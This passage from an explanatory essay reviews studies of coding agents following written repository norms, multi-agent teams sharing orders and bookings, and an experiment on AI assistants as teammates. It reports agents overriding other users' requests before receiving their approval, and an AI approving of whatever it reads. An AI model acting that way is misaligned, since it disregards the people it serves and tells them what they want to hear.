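He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, measured the two separately. In one of their tasks, an agent added an option to Jinja, an open-source program for generating web pages. It wrote tests and updated the documentation, and the code passed all 171 checks. But the agent didn't add an entry to the list of changes, which Jinja's guide for contributors requires but the task description hadn't mentioned.

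The researchers built a system that searches a project for norms like this and gives them to the agent in writing. They tested it on 121 tasks with three models. Compliance with requirements like the changelog one rose by 32% to 45% in relative terms, so an agent that had met 40 of every 100 would now meet between 53 and 58. The share of code that passed its tests also rose, but not significantly. Written norms can therefore help a good deal with the problems that lead reviewers to send work back, and an evaluation based only on tests will miss most of that benefit.

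Agents follow instructions less consistently in everyday projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions in 621 versions of such files with 6,541 changes agents made to 268 repositories. Agents followed the checkable instructions more often than not. But they tended to follow some instructions consistently and others almost never, and this pattern varied with the agent and the kind of instruction. A team therefore can't assume that each rule it writes will work most of the time. Some may not work at all, and the team can only find out which by checking.

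### House rules after the pad thai incident

Coding agents usually answer to one person at a time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests what happens when several people each have their own agent and the agents have to share something. In one set of scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 simulated users order food through a shared cart with a spending limit or book a trip together. One user makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish, and the researchers check whether the final order or booking respects it. Language models play all the agents.

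For comparison, a single coordinator agent handled all the users' requests. The researchers then reran the teams with written house rules. Under the rules for one food scenario, nobody may check out until everyone has something in the cart, and nobody may remove or swap another person's items without a message of approval from that person's agent.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
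| Request respected: team without house rules | 44% | 37% |
| Request respected: team with house rules | 58% | 61% |
| Request respected: single coordinator | 88% | 75% |
| Runs in which an agent overrode the request, without rules | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Runs in which an agent overrode the request, with rules | 73.4% | 58.0% |

The rules helped, but the teams still did clearly worse than a single agent that had all the information. When agents overrode a request in another user's part of the order, more than 90% of those edits still came before any message from that user's agent. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the agents fail partly because they don't do what they have been told.

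Part of the problem was that agents often placed the order before a teammate's message had reached them. When the researchers replayed failed runs without changes, 46% succeeded with Opus and 30% with Sonnet. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73% and 62% succeeded. Blocking early checkout seems to work better than instructing agents to wait.

Written instructions worked much better in another setting, where each caller to a fully booked clinic had a separate agent. Urgent patients needed an appointment that day, even if this meant moving somebody else's. Without instructions, many agents offered a waiting list or a later date. The researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information they heard from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus and from 65% to 92% with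 Sonnet, above the coordinator's 84% and 74%. Only the teams received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator given the same instructions.

Instructions may have worked better in the clinic than at lunch because the agents failed for different reasons. Many of the clinic agents had the facts they needed but chose badly, and one sentence could correct the choice. The lunch agents often lacked a fact because a message hadn't arrived yet, and a rule about respecting other people's wishes can't supply that information. The written principles in the crossing game likewise helped where both players could see everything that mattered.

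The experiment included no people, as users or as a comparison group, so it doesn't measure what human-AI teams lose. Sixteen colleagues sharing a lunch order would probably override each other sometimes too.

### Why some of it won't go on the page

A team can write down only the knowledge it is aware of having. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer who keeps making the same correction to an agent's code. The agent catches and logs every kind of error, but the project's convention is to convert low-level errors into the project's own error types. The engineer recognizes the fault every time, but the rule is not in the agent's instructions. The paper proposes that the agent notice the repeated correction and draft a rule for the team to approve.

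Explicit instructions suit knowledge that leaves a visible trace, but a scrub nurse's sense of when a surgeon is about to need a clamp leaves much less of one. The nurse might write "hand over the clamp when the vessel tears" and leave out the change in the surgeon's posture half a second earlier, because the nurse has never consciously noticed it.

Exceptions are another problem, which He and colleagues illustrate with Jinja's filters, small functions that process a list. Several filters that turn a list into a single value return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty, which suggests that all such filters do. But the filter that adds up numbers returns zero, and the one that joins pieces of text returns an empty text. The correct rule covers only filters that select one item from the list. A programmer who knows Jinja would hardly think of the other two as exceptions, since they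 wouldn't expect a sum to be "undefined". Even after the researchers' system had checked its rules against the code, only 86% of a sample were right. At that rate, a file of 50 rules would contain about seven mistakes, and an agent might follow those as faithfully as the rest.

Office norms are even harder to turn into instructions, because there is no code to check them against. One example is the rule the analyst learned over lunch, that nobody messages the whole team in the evening. It presumably doesn't apply if the website is down, if a client needs an answer before morning, or in the week before a launch. Those three conditions can combine in eight ways (2³), and the team has probably never discussed most of them. People handle a new situation by remembering why the rule exists, so writing down the reason is often more useful than listing the exceptions.

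Norms also change without notice. If the manager who hated evening messages leaves, people will start sending them again within weeks, and perhaps no one will think to update the instruction file. Keeping the instructions current is extra work, and 52.7% of the repositories in the census already have rules about the instruction files themselves.

An agent could instead ask whenever it isn't sure. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss an assistant that manages somebody's calendar. The assistant may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and the user will rarely have said which is which. An assistant that asked every time would be nearly useless, but one that never asked would eventually cancel the wrong thing. They suggest that the agent keep an explicit record of what it believes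 about a person, including its evidence and uncertainty, and revise it as it learns. Such a record would be a written counterpart to one part of the mental model that human teammates share, with the advantage that the person could read and correct it.

### The case for accepting the loss

Some teams may not need to replace what they lose. The best evidence for this comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble in the summer of 2024, published in *Organization Science* in 2026. Each person spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as coming up with a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, which is how the company normally starts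 such projects. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them.

| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Average length | Picked the best of their own five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 412 words | About 50% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | About 37% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | About 37% |

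One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it (+0.37 versus +0.24, a gap small enough to be chance). Even equal quality would help an employer, because a hundred employees could produce 100 proposals individually with AI, compared with 50 of similar quality in pairs. Working individually would also avoid the trouble of finding a time when both departments can meet, which the company's executives had complained about.

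AI also seemed able to replace the partner's expertise. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. People with AI also became more enthusiastic over the day than pairs without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, though AI more than doubled it and the experts may have rewarded it. The researchers found no link between length and quality among people without AI, and the first short ideas were already better with AI.

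They also estimate how much of the gain came from replacing a colleague. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 and of pairs' work by only about 0.15. They infer that about 40% of the individual gain is help that anyone would get, and that the other 60% replaces what a partner provides. This estimate is only indicative, as they say, because pairs without AI started from a higher level, and a proposal that is already good may be harder to improve.

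More importantly, the task required little tacit coordination. Most of the partners hardly knew each other and worked together for one day by video call, so the pairs had little shared history to lose. They only had to write a proposal, not build the product, revise the plan when the factory objected, or bring a new colleague up to date. Nothing depended on two people acting at the same moment. The participants had also worked at the company for more than ten years on average. They already knew what their bosses would accept and could supply the unwritten rules themselves, so the AI never had to learn any.

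A human partner may still help in two ways. Pairs without AI were better at picking the best of their own ideas. The researchers suggest that a colleague is more likely to object than an AI, which tends to approve of whatever it reads. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI, although that difference was not quite significant (p = .061). A company looking for one exceptional product may want to keep the second person.

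The experiment also shows that debating whether AI is a teammate settles little. The AI was a chat assistant that waited for questions, so Shneiderman could reasonably call it an excellent tool, even though the paper's title calls it a teammate.

### People who also work from written records

Human teams often do without tacit cues too. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high turnover replace shared experience with explicit procedures. On a noisy radio channel, "roger that" replaces a nod. An open-source project may receive changes from people who have never met the maintainers and may never come back, so it needs a guide like Jinja's. Human strangers and AI agents get the same instructions from such a guide.

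This makes a remote colleague a fairer comparison for an AI teammate than someone at the next desk. If a colleague who works by chat would also have missed the sigh, the loss comes from working remotely, not from working with an AI. In the studies of code review, the difference between agents and people was modest. Farrag found that reviewers pointed people to existing code almost as often as they pointed agents to it.

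But people who work remotely also rebuild some tacit coordination through what they write to each other, as the human pairs in the basket experiment did with their short names. A regular contributor to an open-source project learns from a few reviews that one maintainer likes small changes and another wants to see the reason for a change first. So the success of remote teams shows that people can coordinate without seeing each other, but not that documents are enough for a partner that picks up little that isn't stated.

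A direct test would be to give human strangers and current agents the same repository, guide and message history, then count how many norms each breaks on the first and tenth contributions. The tenth count would be more informative, because an agent with no memory of its first nine contributions might still be relying on the guide alone.

### What a team gains by writing things down

Explicit rules have advantages over tacit ones, and some of these advantages have nothing to do with AI. A team can check whether people and agents follow a written rule. Voria and colleagues turned many of the instructions in their sample into small programs that do this automatically, which would be impossible for a rule that nobody had put into words.

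Norms are also easier to teach when they are written down. The written skill rankings helped the groups that assembled radios, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote better Hanabi programs when it had the human conventions in writing. A new employee can read the rules on the first morning instead of learning them by making mistakes.

People can also argue with a written rule. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* recommends that teams treat norms like code, so that a colleague reviews each new one and the team removes it when it no longer applies. The record then shows who introduced a rule and when, which helps after something has gone wrong. Writing a rule down also helps people who dislike it, because they can object to it openly, whereas the analyst who was teased for working the night shift could hardly object to a norm that nobody admitted to having.

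In the invoice example, the veteran's warning about the client's accounting system could become a test that fails whenever somebody changes the date format in that file. The test would take a few minutes to write and would catch the change whether the agent, the newcomer or a tired veteran made it. It would also remain after the veteran left. But somebody has to think of writing it, and the veteran hadn't in six years, perhaps because it was always easier to mention the problem.
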